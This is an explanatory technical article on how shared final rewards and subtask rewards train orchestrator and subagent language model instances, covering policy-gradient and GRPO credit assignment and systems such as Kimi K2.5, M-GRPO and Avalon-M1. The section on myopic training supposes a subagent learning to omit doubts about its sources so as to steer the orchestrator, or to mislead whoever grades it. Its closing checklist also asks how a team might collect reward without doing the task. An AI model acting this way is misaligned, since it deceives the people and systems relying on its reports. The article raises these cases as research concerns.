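# Shared final rewards for orchestrator and subagent instances in language model training

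## Orchestrators, subagents and the reward at the end of the task

Several running copies of a language model, called instances, can work on a task as a team. One instance, the orchestrator (also called a lead agent, main agent or planner), splits the task and starts the others, the subagents (also called workers). Each subagent does one part and sends back a report. Each instance has its own context, the text the model reads before it produces the next word, but several instances can share the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers train such teams by reinforcement learning, in which the system attempts a task, receives a numerical score called a reward, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In the simplest scheme, every instance receives the same score, called a shared reward, when the orchestrator gives its final answer.

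A subagent ends when it returns its report, but a shared reward depends on what the orchestrator then does with that report. So the choice of reward determines whether a subagent learns to do its own job well or to help the whole team get a good result.

### One complete attempt at a task

Suppose a user asks who was born first, the highest-ranked person from China or the highest-ranked from the United States on the 2025 Forbes list. This question simplifies a worked example in the orchestrator's prompt for the web-search system in *WideSeek-R1* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

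1. The orchestrator reads the question, writes out a plan, and calls a tool that starts two subagents. One receives the instruction "Find the highest-ranked person from China on the 2025 Forbes list and report the name and birth year"; the other receives the same instruction for the United States.
2. The two subagents run at the same time. Each searches the web, opens a few pages and writes a short report.
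3. The orchestrator waits for both reports, compares the birth years, and answers. Had a report been incomplete, it could have started more subagents first.
4. A checker compares the answer with a stored correct one and gives 1 for a match, 0 otherwise.

All of this, from the first prompt to the final answer, is one rollout. If the subagent for China gets the birth year wrong by two years but the error doesn't change who was older, the answer is still right and the whole rollout scores 1, so the bad report is rewarded too. If both reports are correct but the orchestrator mixes up the two names, the subagents score 0 along with the orchestrator. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each instance, message or decision contributed to the final score. Xu and colleagues list it among the limitations of their system, because the final reward cannot separate poor orchestration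 from a subagent's mistake.

Actual rewards are often more complicated than 1 or 0. *PARSER* (2026), a system for reading long documents, uses a plain exact-match score, but in *WideSeek-R1* the answer is a table, so most of the reward comes from a score between 0 and 1 for how well its cells match the correct ones. *WideSeek-R1* also adds small bonuses for valid formatting and for using the browser, and subtracts a penalty for excessive length. *Multi-Agent Tool-Integrated Policy Optimization* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives correctness a weight of 0.9 and well-formed tool calls a weight of 0.1.

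### Why developers use teams

The main reason is that a context has a limited length. Search results and web pages fill it quickly, and Mo and colleagues add that much of this material is noise that disrupts the model's planning even before the context is full. A subagent keeps the raw pages in its own context and passes on only a summary. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes subagents as such filters in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025).

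Teams are also faster. Anthropic cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries by running three to five subagents at once and letting each use several tools in parallel. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) reports that a team answers up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent.

It is harder to say whether teams are better than single agents given the same resources. Anthropic found that a team scored 90.2% higher than a single agent on an internal research test, but also that its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens (word fragments read or written by the model) as a chat. On a public browsing test, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. In *WideSeek-R1*, a small model scored 20.1% on a table-filling benchmark when it worked alone and 31.2% as a team, before any training of the team. After training, the single agent reached 28.1% and the team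 40.0%. But the trained team took an average of 91 turns per task and the trained single agent took 7, so some of the gap is probably due to the extra work. Extra work is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since Xu and colleagues also gave a single untrained agent more and more turns and found that its score levelled off early, which they attributed to its fixed context length.

Separating the contexts in *WideSeek-R1* has a drawback, because nearly all of a subagent's information about the purpose of its work has to come from the orchestrator's instruction. Besides that instruction, a subagent's context contains only a general prompt for its role, its own text and its search results. It doesn't include the user's question or anything from the other subagents. The orchestrator's context contains the question, its own text and the subagents' closing messages, with their reasoning removed by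 the system.

Anthropic's early orchestrators wrote instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The company concluded that an instruction needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Mo and colleagues also repeated the user's original question in the subagent's prompt, which they report improved results substantially. The designer can therefore set how much a subagent knows about the larger task separately from the reward.

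### How the reward changes the model

In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in each situation. Here the policy is the language model, usually written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. The situation is the text in the model's context, and the action is the text it produces next, which may include a tool call. A *trajectory*, written $\tau$, is the sequence of everything the policy read and wrote during an attempt. Its *return*, $R(\tau)$, is the total reward along the way. If the only reward is a score at the end, the return is that score.

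Training aims to raise the average return, $J(\theta)$. Nobody can compute directly how a change in billions of weights would affect a checker's verdict on an answer that took an hour of web searches to find. Policy-gradient methods avoid the difficulty. They let the model make many attempts and then shift the weights so that the text in high-scoring attempts becomes more probable:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\tau) \,\big]$$

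The left side is the direction in which to move the weights. On the right, $\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\tau)$ is the direction that would make the trajectory $\tau$ more likely, and the return sets how strongly to push in that direction. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over attempts. The logarithm turns the probability of a whole trajectory into a sum with one term for each piece of text the model wrote. Outside text, such as a web page, drops out of the sum because the weights played no part in producing it. In practice, programmers exclude it by masking its tokens. *PARSER* trains only its orchestrator, so it also masks the subagents' reports, as it would any other search result.

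Used in this raw form, a 1-or-0 reward is a poor teacher. Every success gets the same push whether the question was trivial or nearly impossible, and a failure gets no push at all. It helps to replace the return with an *advantage*, which measures how much better an attempt went than one would have expected. Some methods train a second network, called a critic, to supply the expectation. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as fast becoming the standard for training agents, needs no critic. It runs the same task several times and compares the scores:

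$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

$R_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, $\bar{R}$ the mean of the group and $\sigma_R$ its standard deviation. Take four attempts at the Forbes question. If one succeeds and three fail, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If three succeed and one fails, the successes get +0.58 and the failure −1.73. The rare outcome teaches the most. If all four attempts score the same, every difference from the mean is zero and the group teaches nothing. (The standard deviation is then zero too, and *ECOD* (2026), like many versions, adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by it.)

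*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts the mean but leaves out the division, which would turn the first example into +0.75 and −0.25. Most versions also clip the update, so a token stops contributing to it once the token's probability has moved a set distance in the favoured direction.

None of these adjustments distinguishes between the steps within an attempt. As *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026) points out, every action in a trajectory receives the same advantage, so the training signal reflects whether the attempt succeeded but not which steps helped. With one agent, this is a minor problem that can average out over many attempts. In a team, each agent's score also depends on what the other agents did.

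### Several actors with one reward

The decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, is a model of this situation that long predates language models. It consists of a set of actors, the possible states of the world, a set of actions for each actor, a rule for how their combined actions change the state, a rule for what each actor observes, and one reward that they all share. No actor sees the whole state, so each chooses based on its own history of observations and actions. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, apply the model to a team of language model instances, where an action is a piece of text and the hidden state includes the other instances' contexts and unread messages. The model fits an orchestrator less well, because the standard definition fixes the number of actors in advance. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent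 Systems through Orchestration Traces*, adds actions that start and stop actors. Zhang offers the extended model as a vocabulary for comparing systems and doesn't prove new theorems about what such teams can learn.

### Horizon and myopic training

The *horizon* of an instance is how far ahead training teaches it to consider consequences. Reinforcement learning usually sets this with the discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward twenty steps away counts for about an eighth of its value. With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts. GRPO in the form above has no discount factor and gives the first token of an attempt the same advantage as the last.

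In a team, the horizon also depends on which events can affect the score. Under a shared reward, a subagent's horizon extends beyond the end of its own run, through the orchestrator's later decisions, to the checker's verdict. Under a *subtask reward*, which depends only on how well the subagent did its assigned part, the horizon ends with the subagent's report. Training that counts only consequences within such a short horizon is *myopic*.

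Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, care about this because reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that raised the score. A subagent in the Forbes example can help the team by reporting the right year. It could also help by leaving out a doubt about its source, if mentioning the doubt tends to make the orchestrator run a second search and get confused. A shared reward reinforces both behaviours, and the second amounts to steering the orchestrator's decisions by controlling what it knows. A subtask reward doesn't depend on the final answer, so it doesn't reinforce the omission for its effect on that answer, though a subagent may still learn to mislead whoever grades the subtask. Some researchers favour myopic training as a safety measure for reasons like these. The horizon describes only what training rewards, so experiments are needed to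 find out what a trained model does in unfamiliar situations.

In an experiment by Jha and colleagues, four instances of a small model each held a private number, and at least one had to submit all four in order. When the whole team shared one reward, it succeeded 93% of the time. When each instance earned a reward only for its own correct list, success fell to 13%, although the instances could still send messages. During training, these instances increasingly read their teammates' numbers before sending their own, and many never sent theirs, since sending a number helps only the others. On a second task, searching a maze that any instance could solve alone, the two kinds of reward worked about equally well.

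These were teams of equals with no orchestrator, and the experimenters trained each version only once, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The result also applies only partly to subagents. A subagent with a subtask reward is scored on its report, so it has no reason to withhold the report, but it also has no reason to include useful information that its own grader does not count.

Someone who sets up this kind of training has to make a series of connected choices, and can take them in this order:

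- How does the final score become an update to the text that each instance wrote?
- Which roles learn? The subagents can be frozen, with weights that stay fixed while the orchestrator trains, or both roles can learn from the same rollouts.
- Do the roles share one set of weights or have separate ones?
- What should each role's reward depend on? Earlier systems of managers and workers offer some precedents, and a separate score for each subtask is one option.
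- If the final reward is to be divided, how much goes to each role and each call to a subagent?
- Does a subtask need a separate subagent at all, or can one agent open a branch in its own context and later replace it with a summary?
- How might the team collect reward without doing the task, for instance by starting subagents that achieve nothing, and how would anyone notice?
- Should subagents receive only subtask rewards for the sake of safety? The answer depends on what developers have seen in large trained teams, and on whether a short-lived subagent picks up the orchestrator's horizon in the first place.

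## How one final reward reaches every instance

A checker scores only the orchestrator's final answer, but training on that score also changes the probability of text that subagents wrote earlier. This happens because the policy-gradient formula contains $\log P_\theta(\tau)$, the log-probability of the whole rollout $\tau$, which in a team includes everything that every instance wrote.

### A sum over instances and tokens

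Number the instances in a rollout from 0 to $K$, with the orchestrator as instance 0. Instance $k$ writes the tokens $y_{k,1}, y_{k,2}, \dots, y_{k,T_k}$, and $c_{k,t}$ is its context just before it writes token $t$. Mo and colleagues work out the gradient for a planner and workers that run on one model. As with a single agent, $\log P_\theta(\tau)$ is a sum over the text that the model wrote, except that the sum now covers the workers' text as well as the planner's. With the advantage $A(\tau)$ in place of the return, one rollout contributes this to the update:

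$$g(\tau) = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \sum_{t=1}^{T_k} A(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{k,t} \mid c_{k,t})$$

All tokens in a rollout share the same advantage, whichever instance produced them. If one of four attempts at the Forbes question succeeds, every token in that attempt gets +1.73, including the search queries of a subagent whose report the orchestrator barely used. Jha and colleagues give every token of every team member the same advantage in this way, and compare whole teams instead of estimating what each member contributed.

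If the instances share weights, all their terms add up to one update. If they have separate weights, each set of weights is updated using only the terms from its own instances, and a frozen subagent's terms drop out. Peshkin, Kim and colleagues proved in *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* that when each agent follows the gradient for its own weights, using only its own history and the common reward, the updates are identical to those of a central learner that trains the same separate policies together. The proof requires all the agents to learn at the same time.

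Mo et al. and Jha et al. also divide the sum by the number of tokens the team wrote, so that long rollouts don't count more than short ones. As a side effect, each token in a subagent's report gets less weight when the rest of the team writes a lot.

### Which consequences count

Most tokens in a successful rollout had little to do with its success, but over many rollouts the pushes on them cancel. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so training can't raise one without lowering others:

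$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid c)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid c) = \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid c) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Suppose the average final score is the same whichever token comes next. Then the score multiplies a sum that equals zero, and the average push is zero. In general, with the plain return as the multiplier, the average push in context $c$ is

$$\sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid c)\, \big[\, Q(c,y) - V(c) \,\big]$$

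Here $Q(c,y)$ is the average final reward if the instance writes $y$ in context $c$ and every instance then carries on as usual. $V(c)$ is the average of $Q(c,y)$ over all the tokens the instance might have written. The difference is the token's effect on the final reward.

Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, proved a general version for any process that combines random choices with fixed rules. Multiplying the term for each random choice by the rewards that choice can influence gives the right gradient. They also showed that one can subtract a baseline from those rewards without changing the average gradient, as long as the choice doesn't influence the baseline. The group mean in GRPO almost meets this condition, but it includes the rollout's own score. In a group of four, this shrinks the average gradient by a quarter without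 changing its direction.

A subagent's report can affect the score through steps taken after the subagent has ended. Suppose the subagent for China adds that two sources disagree about the birth year. The orchestrator reads this and starts a third subagent to settle the matter. That subagent finds another source, and the orchestrator then answers. These later steps all depend on the remark, so they all enter into $Q$ for its words. The subagent for the United States worked in parallel and never saw the remark, so its searches do not depend on it. Its mistakes still change the score in individual rollouts, but they are equally likely whatever the China subagent writes.

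This calculation doesn't depend on whether a subagent is still running, because the training program computes the update afterwards from the recorded text. The delay before the reward doesn't matter either, because GRPO doesn't discount the reward. Peshkin and colleagues used a discount factor, as is common in older work on teams. If there were 2,000 tokens between a subagent's report and the final answer, even a mild discount factor of 0.999 per token would shrink the reward to about 14% of its size.

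### Four rollouts with two subagents

Giving every instance the same final reward can be far from rewarding good work. In an invented example, an orchestrator gives one subtask to subagent A and another to subagent B, and the training program runs the same task four times. In rollout 2, A makes an error, but the orchestrator notices and repairs it. It never manages to repair an error by B.

| Rollout | A's report | B's report | Final score | Everyone's advantage under a shared reward | A's advantage under a subtask reward |
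|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | wrong | right | 1 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | right | wrong | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The mean final score is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5, so the shared reward gives each success an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. The update therefore makes A's correct report in rollout 3 less likely and its wrong report in rollout 2 more likely. A's right reports received +1 and −1, an average of zero, and so did its wrong ones. B's right reports both received +1 and its wrong ones both received −1. The updates train only B to be accurate, because only B's accuracy changes the result.

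If A is instead scored on its own subtask, with 1 for a right report and 0 for a wrong one, the mean and standard deviation are again 0.5. But A now gets a normalized reward of +1 whenever it is right and −1 whenever it is wrong, whatever B and the orchestrator do. This reinforces doing the subtask well, whereas a shared reward reinforces whatever improves the final result, and in this example the two rewards agree for B but not for A.

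The zero for A is correct if only the final score matters, since the orchestrator fixes A's errors every time. Suppose instead that it repairs only a fraction $r$ of them, and that B is right half the time. The team then succeeds in half of the rollouts where A is right and in a fraction $r/2$ of those where A is wrong, so A being right raises the team's success rate by $(1-r)/2$. A therefore has less incentive to be accurate as the orchestrator gets better at repairing its errors. The gain from A being right is 0.5 if the orchestrator repairs none of them and 0.05 if it repairs 90%.

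A reward can account for the tokens that repairs use. Jha and colleagues multiply a successful team's score by 1 − f/4, where f is the fraction of its token allowance that the team used. If the team in the example used 40% of its allowance in rollout 1 and, because of the repair, 50% in rollout 2, those rollouts would score 0.9 and 0.875. A's right reports would then earn an average of about +0.014 and its wrong ones −0.014. These are the signs a designer would want, but the push on A is only about a seventieth of the push on B.

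A shared reward can also reinforce bad reports. If an obviously broken report from A makes the orchestrator recheck everything, and the recheck catches B's errors too, then A's bad reports raise the team's average score.

Teams can also get stuck with a lower reward than they could achieve. Peshkin and colleagues describe a game in which the first player chooses between a safe option with a reward of 5 and a joint option. The joint option gives a reward of 10 if both players then pick the same action, and -10 if they don't. If the second player picks too randomly, the first does best by choosing the safe option. The second player's choice then never affects the reward, so it doesn't learn to be predictable, and the team stays at 5. Something similar could happen if an orchestrator learns to ignore an unreliable subagent. The subagent's reports would then have no effect on the score, so a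 shared reward wouldn't teach it to improve.

### Why larger teams get a noisier signal

The four rollouts were balanced, with every combination of right and wrong appearing once. Suppose rollout 4 had instead repeated rollout 3, with A right and B wrong. The scores and advantages would be the same, but A's one wrong report would get an advantage of +1, and its three right ones would get +1, −1 and −1. That update favours wrong reports from A purely because of when B failed. Such accidents cancel out over many groups, but how many it takes depends on the size of the team.

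Suppose $n$ subagents are each right half the time, and the final score is the fraction that are right. One subagent's success raises the score by $1/n$, while the other subagents' results add noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n-1}/(2n)$. The ratio of effect to noise is $2/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 1 in a team of five and 0.2 in a team of 101. Averaging over rollouts reduces noise by the square root of their number, so the larger team needs about 25 times as many rollouts to show one subagent's effect equally clearly. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores, as GRPO does, doesn't help, because it scales the effect and the noise equally.

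Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, derived a bound on the extra variance that the other agents' random choices add to one agent's gradient, and it grows linearly with the number of agents. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, write the total approximately as

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{g}^{\,i}) \approx \sigma^2_{\text{self}} + (N-1)\,\sigma^2_{\text{others}}$$

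where $\hat{g}^{\,i}$ is the gradient estimate for agent $i$ in a team of $N$. The first part comes from the agent's own random choices and the second from everyone else's. They measured the variance in a one-step game in which each agent places a unit of demand on one of several resources and all of them share the cost of congestion. It rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to about 5,700 with 1,500 agents. That is about 640 times the variance for 300 times the agents, somewhat steeper than the formula but of the same order.

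Variance alone can mislead, though, because a checker that returns 1 or 0 limits how much the score can vary, whatever the size of the team. With such a checker, the problem is that each agent's effect on the score shrinks as the team grows. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) gives an artificial cooperative game where the chance that an update goes in the right direction falls exponentially with the number of agents, even though the variance of the gradient also falls.

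These results concern policy gradients, so a better algorithm might seem to offer a way out. Bagnell and Ng (2005), in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, proved that there is a limit for any algorithm that learns only from the team's overall reward. In their problem, each of $n$ agents chooses once between two actions. One action is right and scores 1, the other scores 0, and the learner sees only the average score of the team. To guarantee a result within 0.05 of the best possible average, the learner needs at least this many trials in the worst case:

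$$m \ge \frac{0.32\,n + \log(1/4)}{\log(n+1)}$$

The proof works by counting. The average of $n$ ones and zeros can take only $n+1$ values, so $m$ trials can produce at most $(n+1)^m$ different records. A learner that follows fixed rules can therefore end up with at most $(n+1)^m$ different policies. But there are $2^n$ possible patterns of right actions, and any one policy is nearly right for only a tiny fraction of them, which shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows. With too few trials, the learner's possible policies can't cover all the patterns. (A short extension of the argument covers learners that use randomness.)

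The formula gives less than one trial for 10 agents, so it rules nothing out for teams of the size Anthropic describes. It gives about 7 trials for 100 agents, 46 for 1,000 and 2,800 for 100,000. Bagnell and Ng illustrate the last case with a city of 100,000 traffic lights and say learning may take on the order of 100,000 days, an estimate that leaves out the logarithm. A checker that returns only 1 or 0 provides even less information per trial, so replacing $n+1$ with 2 in the same count raises the figure for 100 agents from about 7 to 44.

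Bagnell and Ng's bound is for agents that each have something different to learn, so it doesn't apply directly to copies of one language model. Because the copies share weights, they can all benefit when one of them learns to check its sources. The bound applies better to learning that is specific to each role or kind of subtask. Developers can also reduce the noise by estimating each instance's contribution separately.

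If the learner received every agent's own score, a single trial would solve the problem in the proof, because any agent that scored 0 should switch. Bagnell and Ng also consider harder problems, with several steps and agents that affect their neighbours. With local rewards, the number of trials for these problems needs to grow only with the logarithm of $n$, provided that each agent directly affects only a few others, the learner is told which ones, and it explores enough.

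They tested the difference on a simulated network of computers that fail at random, where a failure makes neighbouring computers more likely to fail and each agent decides when to reboot its machine. With the global reward, the number of examples a basic policy-gradient learner needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents. With local rewards, it stayed about the same at every size they tried, up to more than 100 agents. But they warn that the local version is not guaranteed to find the best policy for the whole network, because failures can spread beyond an agent's neighbourhood and its local reward gives it no incentive to prevent that.

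## Choosing which roles to train: the orchestrator alone or every role

A developer has to decide whether to train the subagents before deciding how to score them. The developer can freeze the subagents and train only the orchestrator, or co-train both roles from the same rollouts. Zhang describes freezing as the cheapest and most common arrangement, but it can't improve the subagents' skills. Co-training can, but it risks making learning unstable.

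### Frozen subagents in Kimi K2.5

Moonshot AI trained its open model Kimi K2.5 to direct subagents, using a method the Kimi Team calls parallel-agent reinforcement learning (PARL). The orchestrator learns when to start subagents and what to ask of them. The subagents stay frozen at checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training. As in *PARSER*, the training program treats the subagents' reports as observations, so only the orchestrator's own tokens enter the update.

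The Kimi Team gives ambiguous credit and unstable training as its reasons for freezing the subagents. The four-rollout example showed the credit problem, where a shared reward made a correct report from A less likely because of B's mistake. Freezing the subagents prevents such updates to them. Training can become unstable because each role is part of the other's environment. If both change at once, the orchestrator may learn to write instructions for subagents that no longer behave the same way.

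Freezing the subagents doesn't solve the credit problem for the orchestrator's own tokens. Suppose a good plan succeeds 60% of the time and a poor one 30%, because the frozen subagents often fail with either plan. If the training program tries each plan once, the results differ 54% of the time, and in about 22% of those cases the poor plan is the one that succeeds, so the update favours it. Such errors average out over many attempts because the subagents stay the same.

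The Kimi Team started with small subagents to save computation and moved to larger ones later. This changed the orchestrator's environment, but only when the developers chose to. They also wrote training tasks, such as searches across many independent sources, that a single agent could hardly finish within its step limit, and they did not tell the model to work in parallel. Temporary bonuses for starting subagents and finishing subtasks encouraged delegation further.

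On wide search tasks, which involve collecting many separate items, item-level F1 rose from 72.8% with a single agent to 79.0% with a team of agents. (F1 is a score that falls when an answer includes wrong items or misses right ones.) According to the Kimi Team's announcement, the team of agents was also 3 to 4.5 times faster on these tasks, and the speedup was larger for better results.

Both figures compare a team with a single agent, not frozen subagents with co-trained ones, so they can't show that freezing was the better choice. They also don't show how much training helped, because a team can do more work in total. On the wide search benchmark, for example, the orchestrator and the subagents could each take up to 100 steps.

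### Puppeteer, an earlier orchestrator of fixed agents

Dang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration*, had already trained an orchestrator over agents that didn't learn. Their system, Puppeteer, has a narrower job than the orchestrator in Kimi K2.5. At each step it picks an agent from a fixed list, but it doesn't write instructions for subtasks. Each entry in the list combines a language model, a way of reasoning (such as criticising or summarising) and a set of tools. Choosing one particular entry ends the task.

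Puppeteer trains its orchestrator with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, without an advantage. The return is the quality of the final answer minus a penalty for each step, and the penalty is larger for later steps. This rewards the orchestrator for choosing agents that use less compute and for stopping early.

Dang and colleagues tested a team of large models and a team of small ones. The large models included GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet, whose weights aren't public, so co-training them was hardly possible. Training the orchestrator raised the large-model team's average score on four benchmarks from 0.689 to 0.773. The small-model team's average rose only from 0.627 to 0.632, and its scores fell on two of the benchmarks. But when every agent ran on the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B, the average rose from 0.507 to 0.615. Token use fell during training in almost all settings.

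An orchestrator can learn a good deal about using fixed agents, although the gain varies widely. It can't give them an ability that none of them has.

### M-GRPO: frozen and co-trained subagents compared

*Multi-Agent Deep Research* (Hong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) directly compares training both agents with freezing the subagent. Its method, M-GRPO, extends GRPO to a main agent that plans and answers and a subagent that searches the web and reads pages. Both agents start from the same open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, but have separate weights and train on separate servers.

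The main agent may call the subagent twice in one rollout and ten times in the next, but training programs work best with fixed-size batches. Hong and colleagues run each question eight times and set a target of eight subagent calls per rollout, chosen so that about 99% of rollouts stay within it. The program brings each rollout to eight calls by copying randomly chosen calls if there are too few and dropping calls at random if there are too many. Each question therefore provides 8 trajectories for the main agent and 64 for the subagent.

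The copying also gives every rollout that uses the subagent the same total influence on the subagent's update, so a call in a rollout with two calls has, on average, four times the weight of a call in a rollout with eight. Without the copies, rollouts with more calls would count for more. Training rewards were higher with this alignment than without it, but the version without it also trained on text that older weights had produced, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of copying and dropping.

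The main agent's reward is 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a valid format. The subagent's reward has three parts: 0.1 for a valid format, 0.4 for a correct final answer and 0.5 for the quality of its own work, as judged by a language model. An invalid format brings the reward to zero. Applied to the four invented rollouts of the previous section, with a judge that gives 1 to a right report and 0 to a wrong one, the scheme gives these results:

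| Rollout | A's report | B's report | Final score | A's reward | B's reward | A's advantage | B's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | +1.15 | +1.15 |
| 2 | wrong | right | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.13 | +1.15 |
| 3 | right | wrong | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | +0.13 | −1.15 |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1.15 | −1.15 |

M-GRPO compares all the subagent calls for a question with one another, so the mean here is 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.39. A's right reports now get an average advantage of +0.64 and its wrong ones −0.64, whereas both averages were zero under a shared reward. But a right report from A still gets a far higher advantage if the team succeeds.

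Hong and colleagues call the balance between 0.4 and 0.5 crucial. They argue that too much weight on the final answer makes the signal noisy, and that too much on the judge's score lets the subagent improve in ways that don't help the team. They don't report runs with other weights.

The paper evaluates the trained systems every 25 updates on three benchmarks of web research and general assistance. Co-training beat main-agent-only training on all three throughout, and a single agent earned the lowest reward in training. The paper plots these results without giving exact scores. Each benchmark point averages three test runs, which reduces the effect of chance in testing but not in training. The co-trained team also trained on 64 processors, compared with 32 for the single agent. These results are still the most direct evidence here that freezing the subagents loses some performance, though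 they come from one model and one kind of task, with a reward that already separates good subagent work from bad.

### MetaAgent-X: training the roles in turn

According to *MetaAgent-X* (2026), frozen subagents limit what an orchestrator can achieve. The orchestrator can partly overcome this limit by repeating work. If a frozen subagent finds a fact 30% of the time, and the orchestrator gives the same search to three of them, at least one will succeed about 66% of the time, provided their failures are independent. But the orchestrator has to run three searches and recognise the right report, and it gains nothing on subtasks that the subagent never gets right.

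In this system, a designer writes a short program for each maths or coding problem. The program sets up a team, such as a solver and a critic, and instances called executors do the work. The designer plans once at the start and doesn't read the executors' reports, so it does only part of an orchestrator's job.

For each problem, the designer writes four programs, and the system runs each of them four times. The designer's advantage compares a program's average score with the averages of the other three. Averaging four runs halves the standard deviation due to luck in execution, so a good program is less likely to score badly by chance. The executors' advantages compare each run's score with the scores of all 16 runs. On two editions of AIME, a mathematics contest, this arrangement scored 40.0% and 33.3%, against 33.3% and 30.0% for eight programs run once each. But it used twice as many runs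 per problem, and the contest has only 30 problems a year.

The two roles also take turns. The executors' tokens drive the updates for 30 training steps, then the designer's tokens do so for the next 30. *MetaAgent-X* compares this schedule with three alternatives on an 8-billion-parameter model:

| Whose tokens drive the updates | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Both roles at once | 36.7% | 25.2% |
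| Designer only | 38.6% | 27.5% |
| Executors only | 39.6% | 30.7% |
| Each role in turn | 44.8% | 32.0% |

Training both roles at once improved the team quickly, but then the model collapsed into repeating meaningless tokens and ended up behind both versions that trained a single role. Switching roles after every step also led to a collapse, after about 150 steps. Switching every 10 steps was much more stable, and switching every 30 steps gave the best final reward.

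The collapse is consistent with the proof by Peshkin and colleagues that simultaneous updates add up to the gradient for the whole team, because the proof is about the exact gradient. Real updates are noisy and take steps of finite size. *MetaAgent-X* also normalizes the two roles' advantages separately, so their updates don't add up to exactly the team's gradient.

Training only the executors worked better than training only the designer, whereas PARL trains only the orchestrator. This isn't a clean test of freezing, however. The main experiments use one set of weights for both roles. If the designer-only version did too, training the designer also changed the executors, even though their tokens were left out of the update.

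On six benchmarks, the fully trained 8-billion-parameter system averaged 38.3%, while a single agent trained with GRPO on the same mixture of problems averaged 29.1%. Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of the difference, because the system had already reached 32.2% after being trained to imitate examples from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2. Both roles seem to have improved during reinforcement learning. For half of the 2025 AIME problems that the system could solve only after reinforcement learning, the team structure was unchanged, so better execution must have made the difference. For the other half, the designer chose a different structure. These are only a handful of cases, since the exam has 30 problems in all.

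### Avalon-M1: one collective reward for everyone

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) at General Reasoning updated every role at once, on a much larger scale. They trained a model with 120 billion parameters to work as a small organisation. An instance called the CEO reads the task and hires up to eight specialists, choosing a job description and tools for each. The specialists keep working until the CEO fires them or the task ends. They are less isolated than the subagents described so far, because they post on a message board, share files and can read one another's full working text. All instances share weights.

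After a rollout, the training program adds up the rewards from all instances and gives every token the same advantage, without estimating how much each instance contributed. Zarov and colleagues contrast this with Kimi K2.5's frozen subagents and conclude that a shared advantage is enough to train useful teams.

Two other parts of the design encourage delegation. A time limit, which grew from two hours to just over five during training, favors parallel work if it earns more before the deadline. The design also penalizes hiring fewer specialists than the task allows, so a large team during training doesn't necessarily mean the extra specialists were useful.

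Over 200 updates, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. This average covers single agents as well as teams. After training, an organisation with up to eight specialists beat the same model working alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, by 3.6 percentage points on average across all 16. The best size depended on the task:

| Benchmark | Alone | Up to 2 specialists | Up to 4 | Up to 8 |
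|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench Advanced (mathematical proofs) | 23.8% | 43.7% | 45.2% | 39.0% |
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4% | 30.3% | 34.2% | 37.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 Hard (software) | 27.5% | 35.3% | 29.4% | 23.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 48.3% | 46.1% | 47.2% | 41.6% |

Two other models, which hadn't been trained in this organisation, each did worse in it than they did alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks. Models may therefore need training to work in such a team, though Zarov and colleagues note that these two may just have had trouble with unfamiliar tools.

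Much of the team's gain came from writing more tokens. Zarov and colleagues made a single agent keep working until it had written as many tokens as the eight-specialist team. On the benchmarks where the team had beaten the ordinary single agent, this recovered about four fifths of the gain. Eight independent attempts, with the same model picking the best one, came within a point of the team on average. The team's clearest advantage was speed, since it took about a third as long as the single agent that wrote the same number of tokens.

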